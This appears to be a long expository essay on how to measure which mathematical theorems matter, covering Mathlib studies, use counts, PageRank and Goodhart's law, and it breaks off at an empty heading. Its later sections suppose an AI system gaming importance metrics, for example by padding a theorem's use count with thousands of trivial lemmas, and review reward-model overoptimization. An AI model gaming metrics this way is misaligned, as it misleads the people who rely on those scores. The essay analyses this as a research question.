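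A test due to Édouard Lucas and Derrick Lehmer can prove that 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 is prime. For an odd prime p, the test starts with 4 and then, p − 2 times, squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder on division by 2ᵖ − 1. The number 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly when the last remainder is 0. For p = 7, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime. For p = 136,279,841, the sequence has more than 136 million terms, and nearly all of them have about 41 million digits. Written out, they would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ digits. Unless someone finds a much shorter proof, the efficiency of the statement is above 10¹⁴.

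Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has a proof of a few lines. If we multiply the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that is not on the list. The theorem's efficiency is tiny by comparison, but mathematicians use it all the time and have hardly any use for this one prime.

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives an even more extreme example, the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of any proof of this theorem within the system grows at least in proportion to √k. Changing k from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ makes the statement one character longer but increases this lower bound by a factor of 10⁴⁵.

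Short statements with long proofs are common. A logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables may fit on a page. If no choice of values makes the formula true, that fact is a theorem, but researchers believe that a typical formula of this kind has no proof much shorter than checking all of the about 10³⁰ choices. A program that searched all of mathematics for the highest ratios of proof length to statement length would mostly find long calculations like these.

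### Theorems that shorten the rest of mathematics

The enormous prime scores well because efficiency measures only the work that went into a theorem, not what anyone can do with it. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, measure how much work a theorem saves in proving other statements. They look for a small library of theorems from which many other provable statements follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves the library in this sense.

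For a simple version, suppose that a theorem has a statement of s lines and a proof of p lines, and that u later proofs use it. Without the theorem, each of those proofs would have to repeat its p lines. With it, the library needs the proof once and the statement once, so it saves about

(u − 1)p − s

lines. If the proof has 200 lines, the statement has 2 and five later proofs use it, the saving is 798 lines. If no later proof uses the enormous prime, including it only makes the library longer. Bengio and Whitammer point out that an ugly variant of a known theorem earns nothing either, if it is no shorter and no better at proving other things. Nor does it help to join a hundred theorems with "and", because the combined statement is as long as the hundred separate ones.

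Definitions save space in the same way. Aksenov and colleagues compare them to the decimal system, which lets us write a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes. They measured how long each item in Mathlib would be if we replaced every definition and lemma it uses with its full contents, down to basic symbols. One result in algebraic geometry would have about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. But the typical item has only about 50 to 120 words and symbols as written, however many layers of definitions lie beneath it.

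Aksenov and colleagues propose the ratio of expanded length to written length as one sign of mathematical interest. However, simple statements about complicated objects can also have a high ratio. For example, Mathlib contains the fact that zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreals, a number system. This fact takes 8 words and symbols to write and about 3.6 × 10³¹ when expanded, so its ratio is above 10³⁰. Aksenov and colleagues recognise that such special cases contribute little by themselves, and suggest also counting how much other high-scoring results depend on an item.

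Calculating the best possible compression isn't practical, because a program would have to try an enormous number of possible definitions. We would also have to choose which statements to compress. Bengio and Whitammer choose all provable statements, but most of those are worthless. Barkeshli and colleagues give the example of joining known statements in pairs with "and". If we start with ten statements and keep joining the results in pairs, we have about 100 after one round and 10³² after five. A theorem shouldn't get much credit for shortening the proofs of such statements. If we measured savings only in existing mathematics, a theorem that opens up a new subject would score badly until somebody had developed the subject.

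### Comparing the scores with mathematicians' choices

Aksenov and colleagues didn't test whether their measures agree with human judgement. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested a wide range of measures against choices that mathematicians had already made for other reasons.

Mathlib's contributors usually describe a file's main results at the top of the file. They had marked 3,205 of the library's 237,115 hand-written theorems this way. Gangloff also recorded which theorems appear on four curated lists, including a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and a standard undergraduate curriculum. A third label covers the 1,684 theorems that the library's documentation refers to by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three groups barely overlap.

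For each theorem, Gangloff calculated 15 features that are available as soon as the theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on. Others measure how many areas the proof draws on, how much the theorem resembles earlier ones, and how improbable its wording is according to a language model. Gangloff replaced each value with its percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that theorems in algebra, where proofs are long, would not automatically score higher than theorems in combinatorics, where they are short. The score is a weighted sum of these percentiles. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files and tested them on others.

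The results are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a theorem mathematicians singled out above one they did not. Here, both theorems come from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
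| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The ratio does better than the enormous prime example would suggest, probably because people rarely add pointless calculations to Mathlib. Its AUROC of 0.685 therefore applies to a collection that already leaves out most of the ratio's worst failures.

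Combining the features works much better than using the ratio alone, but even 0.783 is modest when important theorems are rare. It means the average main result ranks above 78.3% of unmarked theorems. If this held across the whole library, about 50,000 unmarked theorems would still rank above the average main result. An editor could use the score to decide which of two theorems to look at first, but not to produce a short list of the best ones.

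### Language models as judges

Gangloff's judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It received each theorem without its name and rated how significant it would seem to working mathematicians, from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). A larger model from the same year ranked the theorems very similarly. Current models are much stronger and might do better.

The table slightly favors the features, because they use the proof and the judge was given only the statement. Gangloff also gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems. On those, its AUROC for main results was 0.761, compared with 0.748 for the features, a difference too small to show which is better. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.790, so each captures some information that the other misses.

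The judge was clearly ahead only on the curated lists, with 0.820 against 0.775. Gangloff attributes this to the judge's familiarity with the canon, the results that courses and surveys treat as landmarks. That familiarity helps in ranking classical theorems, but no course or survey yet covers a theorem that a machine has just proved.

A model can also match people's average opinion without reflecting how much they disagree. Mishra and colleagues compared 12 models with people who had rated contest problems. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. But the spread of a model's ratings usually didn't match the spread of people's. Turning one half of the human ratings for a problem into the other half would mean moving each rating by an average of 9.5 points on the 100-point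 scale. Turning GPT-5's ratings into the human ratings would mean moving each by an average of 21.2 points. The pooled ratings of four models came about as close to the human spread as people did to each other, so a panel of several different models may be better than many answers from one model.

Researchers already use language-model judges to choose between conjectures. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a judge compares pairs of conjectures that started from the same paper, comparing each pair in both orders. It also receives a list of serious objections confirmed by a separate check, such as that a conjecture is already in the literature. This prevents some mistakes, but the choice between two new and plausible conjectures still depends on the model's own judgment.

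### One set of weights for different communities

Gangloff also fitted a single set of weights to all three Mathlib labels. For main results, the shared weights gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that label alone. Guessing would give 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91% of the improvement over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). They kept 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

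The shared weights favour theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, rest on deep chains of earlier results, draw on several areas, differ from earlier theorems and state their hypotheses explicitly. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Individual authors had their own tastes, which were fairly stable from one half of their papers to the other, but these had a small effect.

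The 91% is a share of what the features can predict, which may be a small part of importance. It can therefore be consistent with the disagreement among the 112 mathematicians about one short proof. Mathematicians could agree that main results tend to have deep proofs and still disagree about which deep proofs are worth reading.

Mathlib's weights partly carry over to two other libraries of formal proofs, Metamath and HOL Light, which different communities built on different logical systems. Gangloff applied the weights for the five features that all three libraries share. On Metamath's version of the list of 100 famous theorems, Mathlib's weights scored 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath. On HOL Light's theorems named after people, they scored 0.749, higher than the 0.715 for HOL Light's own weights.

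They did worse than guessing on Metamath's other named results, with an AUROC of 0.416. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. People use them everywhere, but their proofs are short and depend on few earlier results, so a score that rewards depth tends to rank them below ordinary lemmas.

The features were also much weaker on ordinary research papers. Gangloff tried to predict which results in 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 the authors had stated in the introduction. Features of the statement reached only 0.529 and features of the proof 0.626, while the judge reached 0.669. One reason is that a formal proof lists everything it depends on, while a proof written for people omits most of this.

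### Predicting later choices

Many of these theorems were famous long before Gangloff collected the data, so the scores might partly reflect fame. To check this, Gangloff chose four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, fitted the weights to the curated lists as they stood on each date, and ranked the theorems not yet listed. Curators later added 46 to 133 of these theorems, depending on the date. The features predicted the additions with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge with about 0.85 to 0.89.

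These forecasts are less impressive than they sound, because most of the additions were classical results that Mathlib had only recently acquired. One was Roth's theorem from the 1950s, the case of Szemerédi's theorem for three-term arithmetic progressions. Gangloff accepts that the test mainly predicts what curators will do and reveals little about the future of research.

A harder test was to predict which numbered results in each of 4,244 research papers later authors would cite. The features reached 0.569, the judge 0.591 and both together 0.601. A simple rule reached 0.625 using only whether a paper's introduction stated the result and whether the paper called it a theorem, a proposition or a lemma. This suggests that people who know a paper well have usually already indicated which of its results matter. Adding the feature and judge scores to the rule improved it slightly.

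The judge's accuracy was probably not just due to having seen the papers in training. Both the judge and the features predicted the authors' choices better on 1,418 papers released after the models than on the older papers. Gangloff thinks this is because the newer papers' files were more complete.

### Why definitions are different

For theorems in Mathlib, adding measures of later use barely changed the accuracy of the predictions, even though later use is evidence that a theorem helped somebody. When Gangloff combined these measures with the 15 features, the AUROCs for the three labels changed by 0.000, +0.003 and −0.001.

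Mathlib's contributors had marked 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones. Later use predicted these best, with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the features available at the start and 0.549 for the judge. Weights fitted to theorems reached only 0.522. Gangloff also tried to predict which definitions would be among the most used two years later. A definition's form added no information once its current use was known.

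A theory depends on its definitions at least as much as on its theorems. But a score of this kind would have been very unlikely to reflect the value of Bessis's definitions when he wrote them.

### Dull variants

The most revealing test compares each theorem with close relatives. For example, every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9. We can easily produce duller versions:

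- Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 is a sum of two squares. This covers fewer primes.
- Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of at most three squares. This promises less.
- If p is such a prime and n is a whole number, then n²p is a sum of two squares. This is more general, but we only have to multiply both squares by n².

All three are true and follow almost immediately from the original. A mathematician could easily choose which one to put in a textbook.

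Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and kept the variants that an automated prover could prove. Each original theorem was grouped with its remaining variants, typically making six candidates in total. Gangloff fitted new weights for the score using similar groups built from other theorems. With trivial variants removed, the reweighted score ranked the original first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for a random choice.

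This success came almost entirely from one kind of feature, which measured how improbable a statement was given the text before it in the Mathlib file. That text leads up to the original theorem, so the original fits better than a variant. A system that has just invented a theorem has no such text.

With the trivial variants included, the full score ranked the original first in 55% of groups. Without the features that used the surrounding text, this fell to 33%, compared with 21% for a random choice. Even this small advantage seems to come from patterns in how the language model wrote the variants. When Gangloff left one type of variant out of the fitting, and also removed the counts of hypotheses and other arguments, the score ranked the original above weakened versions in 55% of comparisons and above generalisations in 56%, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the original above special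 cases in only 16%.

This matters for any system that searches for theorems with high scores. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a discovery program could rank its proposals by efficiency, and researchers have already built programs that optimize measures of this kind. Such a program might start from a good theorem, change a condition or a constant, and keep whichever version scores best. An AUROC of 0.783 means the score usually ranks a main result above an ordinary theorem elsewhere in the subfield. But during the search, the program has to distinguish a theorem from neighbours with nearly the same proof, the same depth and the same connections to other areas. In the two-squares example, it could produce a new theorem for every n without finding a better idea. An unnecessary condition could even raise the score, because the shared weights give credit for explicit hypotheses.

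Gangloff suggests comparing variants by what each one lets us prove. By that standard, the original two-squares theorem would rank above all three duller versions, since each follows from it in one line. But the program would have to do new mathematics to make the comparison, which takes far more work than calculating a score.

### Mathematics that nobody has read

Every label in Gangloff's study comes from mathematics that people understood well enough to mark, list, name or put in an introduction. Somebody had thought nearly all the theorems they passed over worth writing down too. The study therefore shows how well the scores find the best results in a collection that people had already selected, but not how well they would do on millions of machine-made theorems, most of which nobody would have kept. Machine-written statements appear only in the test with dull variants, where the features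 that didn't depend on the surrounding text were of little use.

Several features would also be hard to interpret in an unfamiliar theory. A percentile within a subfield means little if the theory doesn't belong to one. Proof length may reflect how a machine writes more than how deep the result is. The shared weights lower a statement's score when a general language model, trained on human writing, assigns its wording a low probability. If Grassmann's book appeared today, the vocabulary that discouraged Möbius would probably lower its score.

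## Does later use show which results mattered?

We can wait and see who uses a theorem instead of predicting what it will be good for. The most familiar use is in a later proof. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if two whole numbers have no common factor above 1, we can choose a remainder for each and find a whole number that leaves those remainders when divided by them. For example, 23 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7. Kurt Gödel used this theorem in his 1931 paper on incompleteness to encode a list of numbers, however long, as a pair of numbers.

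A definition can also become the language in which people state new theories. In the 1940s Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane made certain comparisons in topology precise by introducing categories, which are collections of objects with arrows between them. Whole subjects now have basic definitions that use categories. Finally, people use mathematics outside the field, as hospitals do with compressed sensing.

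Use seems the most reliable proxy for importance because it takes some effort. Anyone who relies on a theorem has to learn it, check that its conditions hold, and fit it into an argument that would otherwise have a gap, while a polite citation requires none of that work. Counting uses also doesn't require anyone's opinion.

### Counting uses in a formal library

Lean records every theorem and definition that a proof uses, so we can treat Mathlib as a network in which each item links to everything it uses. The simplest measure is the number of other items that use a given item directly.

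This count can miss essential steps. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a large Lean project working towards the classification theorem for finite simple groups. In places, the project's dependency network narrows to about one item per level. An item there may have only one direct use, even though the final theorem depends on it.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, reduces this problem by giving more weight to users that are heavily used themselves. The score of item i is

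PR(i) = (1 − f)/N + f × (the sum of PR(j)/d(j) over every item j that uses i)

Here N is the number of items, d(j) is the number of items that j uses, and f is usually 0.85. Each item starts with a small basic score and passes on 85% of its total, split equally among the items it uses.

For example, suppose the basic score is 1 and no item uses more than one other. If theorem A has ten users, and nothing uses those ten, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.5. Lemma B has only one user, C, but C has 30 users, and nothing uses those 30. C therefore scores 1 + 0.85 × 30 = 26.5, and B scores 1 + 0.85 × 26.5, or about 23.5, which is higher than A's score even though A has ten times as many direct users.

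### What comes out on top

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, found 8.4 million links among 308,129 items in the February 2026 version of the library. The most used item was one that Lean uses to interpret numerals. The second was the fact that everything equals itself, which 69,580 items use directly. The most used item classed as a theorem, used by 58,686 items, was that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. The Chinese remainder theorem was not in the top 100.

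These rankings partly reflect how Lean works. Lean adds 74.2% of the links automatically, so they don't appear in the source code. Even a + 0 = a brings in items that specify what "+" and "0" mean. A count is hard to interpret when it mixes dependencies that justify a proof with those that software needs to process the text. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) cites earlier work that separated the two for other proof checkers.

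PageRank gives a different list, but it is no more useful. The top item is the technical device for constructing a category, because a cluster of almost 60,000 items depends on it. Li and colleagues also calculated how often each item lies on a shortest path between two others. The real numbers and π, which connect algebra to analysis, rank highly on that measure. No item is in the top ten on all three measures.

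Counting later uses works better for definitions than for theorems. Among the types of object that Mathlib defines, the most used include categories (44,487 users), real numbers (26,637) and topological spaces (25,310). Most mathematicians would agree that these are central. This fits Gangloff's finding that later use helps predict which definitions people single out, but not which theorems.

At the other extreme, 109,088 theorems, or 44.8%, are not used anywhere else in the library. Many are copies that Mathlib's software makes automatically, turning theorems about multiplication into matching theorems about addition whether or not anyone needs them. A theorem can also go unused because it was the goal of a long project. Mathematicians have found many more uses for the methods behind Fermat's Last Theorem than for the theorem itself.

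Mathlib's contributors can label a result a theorem or a lemma, and Lean treats the two identically. Li and colleagues found that theorems have 5.16 users on average and lemmas have 3.52. Use therefore agrees slightly with the contributors' judgement, but more than a third of the theorems have no users.

In *Connected Theorems*, Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied a version of PageRank to ordinary papers. They used a language model to extract 1.88 million theorems from about 102,000 papers and to find which theorems each proof cites. They report rankings of fields rather than individual theorems. The top five fields in recent years were differential equations and dynamical systems, geometry, mathematical physics, algebraic geometry, and probability.

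Their score still depends on expert opinion. A theorem gets extra credit if the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite it. It also inherits part of its paper's score, which is higher if the paper appeared in a leading journal. The researchers haven't yet tested how much the rankings depend on the score's weights. They also miss many uses, because authors often rely on a theorem without naming it. So we can't tell from this work whether use alone would identify the theorems that experts value.

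### Used often and hard to replace

A use count measures how much relies on a result, but not how hard the result would be to replace. The rule that lets us go from a = b and b = c to a = c has the highest use count in Mathlib, and very little mathematics would work without it. But if Mathlib lost the rule, somebody could restore it in a minute.

*Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) reports a search of the proofs in the HOL Light library for intermediate steps worth keeping as lemmas. For each step, the researchers measured how much later proofs used it (U), how much work lay behind it (D), and its length (S). They then checked how many of 1,954 theorems automatic provers could prove with the help of the lemmas they kept.

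| How the researchers chose lemmas | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Mostly by use, U²/S | 966 |
| Mostly by the work behind them, D²/S | 908 |
| By both, UD/S | 1,148 |
| Plain PageRank | 826 |

Multiplying U by D makes sense because a trivial rule about equality has a huge U but a tiny D, while an unused theorem that some enormous number is prime has a huge D but a U of zero. But the best formula depended on the library. On Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, methods based on PageRank did slightly better than those based on U and D.

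The experiment also tested whether past use helps to predict future use. In the strictest version, on a sample of the HOL Light theorems, the researchers chose lemmas using only proofs that came before the theorem to be proved. The share of theorems proved rose from 61.7% to 64.8%. The gain was small, and it came from a mature library in which later proofs resemble earlier ones.

### Uses that took decades or centuries

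Uses outside mathematics can take much longer to appear. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about the remainders of powers. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used it in RSA, a public-key encryption method in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver can read it.

A toy version uses 33 = 3 × 11. To send the number 4, we cube it to get 64, divide by 33, and keep the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 again, and gets remainder 4. The original number comes back because of Euler's theorem. The sender needs only the numbers 33 and 3, while the receiver finds the secret exponent 7 from the factors 3 and 11. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are very hard to factor.

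In 1940, G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used number theory to devise essentially the encryption method now called RSA. A count of later uses would have missed it at first, because the agency kept his work secret until 1997.

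The Radon transform took about half a century to reach hospitals. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function on the plane from its totals along every straight line. A medical scanner has to solve the same problem, because each X-ray measures only the total absorption along its path.

A two-by-two grid shows why many directions help. Suppose the rows add to 3 and 7, and the columns to 4 and 6. The rows could be (1, 2) and (3, 4), or (0, 3) and (4, 3). If we also learn that the diagonal from the top left adds to 5, only the first answer is possible.

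Allan Cormack published his own solution for X-rays in 1963 and 1964, without knowing about Radon's. Godfrey Hounsfield's scanner produced its first image of a patient's brain in 1971. Radon had solved the problem 46 years before Cormack, but he would have received no credit for Cormack's work even if there had been an exact record of who used which paper.

Because of delays like this, a new result with no uses may be worthless or may turn out to be as useful as the Radon transform. Use is a better measure for judging old results, or for comparing results of the same age. AI systems might shorten the delay by searching the literature for mathematics that fits a practical problem, which would have helped Cormack. But RSA also needed electronic communication, and medical scanners needed computers, so faster mathematics can remove only part of the delay.

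### An AI that uses its own theorem

AI can also generate uses of a theorem almost immediately. Suppose we rank a library's theorems by how many results use them, leaving out the rules about equality and other technical items, and the top theorem is a human one used by 8,000 results. If an AI system then proves a theorem T and adds 9,000 lemmas that each rely on T, T takes first place, although no person has ever wanted T or any of the lemmas.

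The lemmas can be as easy to produce as Yates's endless list of squares. If T holds for every whole number n, the system can state 9,000 cases as separate lemmas, and the proof of each one does use T. Later use seemed a reliable measure because producing results that used a theorem took effort, and that effort has almost disappeared.

PageRank can increase T's lead. Call the basic score 1 again, and suppose that nothing uses the 9,000 lemmas and that each lemma uses only T. Then T scores 1 + 0.85 × 9,000 = 7,651. The human theorem has to share its users' scores with other items, since Li and colleagues found that a theorem in Mathlib uses about 31 items on average. If its 8,000 users have average scores, which are about 6.7 times the basic score, the human theorem gets only about

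1 + 0.85 × 8,000 × 6.7/31 ≈ 1,470

T had 12.5% more users than the human theorem, but its PageRank is more than five times as high.

Still, an AI system that builds a theory will have good reasons to use its own results. Barkeshli and colleagues propose that a system for mathematical discovery should be able to run in a closed loop, adding its discoveries to its knowledge and using them to find more. At first, only the system itself would use its theorems. We would need to know whether those theorems helped with problems the system already had or it invented the problems to suit the theorems.

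Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, examined this kind of reuse in LEGO-Prover, a system that saves lemmas for later proofs. Using GPT-4o-mini, an older model, LEGO-Prover produced 189 proofs of competition problems over three runs. It copied a saved lemma word for word in 13 of them, but never the same lemma in two proofs. Current systems may reuse their lemmas much more. Because the system didn't choose the problems, reuse across them would be better evidence of a lemma's importance than 9,000 special cases of one theorem.

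### Which uses should count?

The most obvious fix is to count only outside users. T's score then falls to zero, but so does the score of every new theory that nobody else has learned yet. Lean also has few outside users to count. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries, and Mathlib contains 90.5% of their 388,105 items. The other 24 libraries rely mostly on Mathlib, so they could help rank its theorems, but the ranking would depend heavily on what a few projects happened to need. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an outsider. If a second company's system adds lemmas that use T, those lemmas may be no more valuable than the first system's.

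Another fix, in the spirit of Bengio and Whitammer's measure, is to count a use only if it shortens a proof. If we count only proofs that existed before T, the 9,000 lemmas no longer add to T's count. But a system could publish 9,000 needlessly long proofs first and then publish T, which would shorten them.

Even without cheating, a score based on shorter proofs would miss a theorem that makes something provable for the first time, because there is no earlier proof to shorten. It could also rank equality first again. If the rule about a, b and c saves one line at each of its 58,686 uses, it saves more lines in total than a theorem that cuts one proof from 50,000 lines to 100.

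We could instead discount an author's use of their own work. Bérczi and colleagues give a citation a weight of 1 if the two theorems come from papers with no author in common, 0.1 if they come from different papers that share an author, and 0.05 if they are in the same paper. If we simply added up these weights, 9,000 lemmas in the same paper as T would count as only 450 uses. The system would need more than 160,000 such lemmas for T to overtake a human theorem with 8,000 outside users, but a machine may be able to produce that many.

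The discount can disappear in the formula that Bérczi and colleagues actually use, because it rescales the weights so that the citations in each proof add up to 1. If one of the system's own lemmas cites only T, the citation's weight becomes 0.05/0.05 = 1, the same as for an outside user. If the lemma also cites one outsider's theorem, T's share falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, so the system does best by citing nobody else.

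A fixed discount without rescaling would close this loophole, but it would still treat all of an author's uses alike. If only one AI system works on a theory, a theorem that solved a hundred of the system's old problems loses the same share of its score as a theorem with a hundred special cases.

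## Why does a good measure fail when output is selected by it?

A system that pads its own theorem's use count raises the measure directly. But selecting the highest-scoring results can also make a measure fail, even when nobody tries to influence it.

### Picking the winner

Suppose every result has a true importance V, which nobody can observe, and a score U = V + X, where X is the error. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and importance is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which would be very good for a proxy.

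The standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9 above it. The winner's expected score is therefore about 3.5 in a pool of 100 and 6.9 in a pool of a million. To find how much of that is importance, we can use a rule from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

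expected importance = score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's expected importance is half its score, or about 1.8 in the small pool and 3.4 in the large one. On average, error makes up the other half. Errors average zero over the whole pool, but a result is more likely to win if its error raises its score.

This is still much better than choosing at random, which gives an expected importance of 0. A perfect measure would find results with an importance of about 2.5 and 4.9. But the score becomes less informative near the top, where we most need it. Among results that score above 6.9, the correlation between score and importance is only about 0.2. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign because stricter selection still finds results of greater importance, even as the correlation disappears.

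### When one error can be enormous

Normal errors are almost never more than five standard deviations from the mean. A heavy-tailed error is usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose we keep the error's standard deviation at 1, but let the chance that it exceeds a large number x shrink only in proportion to 1/x³. (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, suitably rescaled, does this.) The correlation over the whole pool is still 0.71, but the winners are very different:

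| Results to choose from | Winner's expected importance, normal error | Winner's expected importance, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed error, the highest score among a million results is typically about 67. No result in the pool is likely to have an importance much above 5, so nearly all of that score is error, and the result selected is hardly more important than a random pick. A larger pool makes the problem worse because it contains more extreme errors.

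*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the measure's error is independent of importance and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected importance of results that score above a threshold falls back to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and importance has no upper limit, the expected importance grows without limit instead.

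Whether a score's error is independent of importance matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for results with an importance below −1 or above 1, but has a normal error with a larger spread for those in between. Nearly all the results with very high scores come from the middle group, so the top-scoring result in an enormous pool will almost certainly have an importance of 1 or less. Selection can also be harmful rather than merely useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw this distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the least important items tend to have the largest errors, and strong enough selection drives expected importance to its minimum.

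These results can also work in our favour if importance has a heavier tail than the error, because a very high score is then due almost entirely to importance. That may well be true of theorems written by people, since a few matter far more than the rest and people seldom write down pointless ones. But machine output could easily have heavy-tailed errors, since a search for efficient theorems would turn up many like the enormous prime.

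Showing that a proxy agrees well with experts overall doesn't rule this out, because both columns of the table start from the same correlation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which studies scores used to train language models, concludes that what matters is accuracy among the highest-scoring outputs. An AUROC computed across all of Mathlib doesn't measure that accuracy.

### Four ways to break the link

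Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for noise. This affects every imperfect measure. The ratings of contest problems suggested that two people's opinions correlate at about 0.27, so if one referee rates a theorem 3 standard deviations above average, we should expect the field's opinion to be only about 0.8 above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' theorem tells us how much to discount a score. The discount can change a ranking. If ten referees give another theorem an average rating of 2, we should expect the field's opinion to be about 1.6 above average, so that theorem should rank higher than the one with a single rating of 3.

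Extremal Goodhart happens when selection favors outputs outside the range where the measure was tested. Imagine that a theorem's importance is x − x²/40, where x is the number of areas of mathematics its proof draws on. If no proof in a library draws on more than four areas, x looks like an excellent measure, since the importance at x = 4 is 3.6. A program that searches for large values of x might reach 40, where the importance is zero. The formula is the same throughout this example, but people had seen only its values for small x. Sometimes the relationship changes, as when machines begin to settle conjectures without new ideas, so that a solution is no longer good evidence of a new idea.

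In causal Goodhart, people act on a symptom of importance instead of its cause. Mathematicians cared about the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of primes, and wanted to understand it better, so they kept looking for new proofs. Gauss found eight, and others have found many more. The number of proofs would therefore be a reasonable proxy for importance. But if a machine wrote 200 proofs of a minor lemma, the lemma would be no more important than before.

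Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. In the traditional story, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A mathematician could similarly create open problems by multiplying two secret 300-digit primes, publishing the product, and asking for its factors. Nobody else is likely to find the factors, but the mathematician can announce them at any time. If we rewarded a system for solving problems that nobody else had solved, it could produce thousands of such problems a day.

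### The experiment with reward models

Nobody has measured these effects for mathematical importance over a wide range of selection, because that would require knowing the true importance of each result. Researchers have measured them for the quality of answers written by language models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and AI companies use its scores as a proxy for human judgement when training other models.

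Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score. They used this model to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. On the rest, they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies for the true score.

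They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy's favourite wins, just as in the selection model above. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far either method had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is its square root, the gain R in the true score is close to

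R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With both methods, the true score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. If the peak comes at the best of 1,000 answers, the formula predicts that the best of about 50 billion would be no better than a random answer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

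Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the true score, because with such errors it would keep rising at a fixed fraction of the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs moving outside the tested range. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

### What later experiments changed

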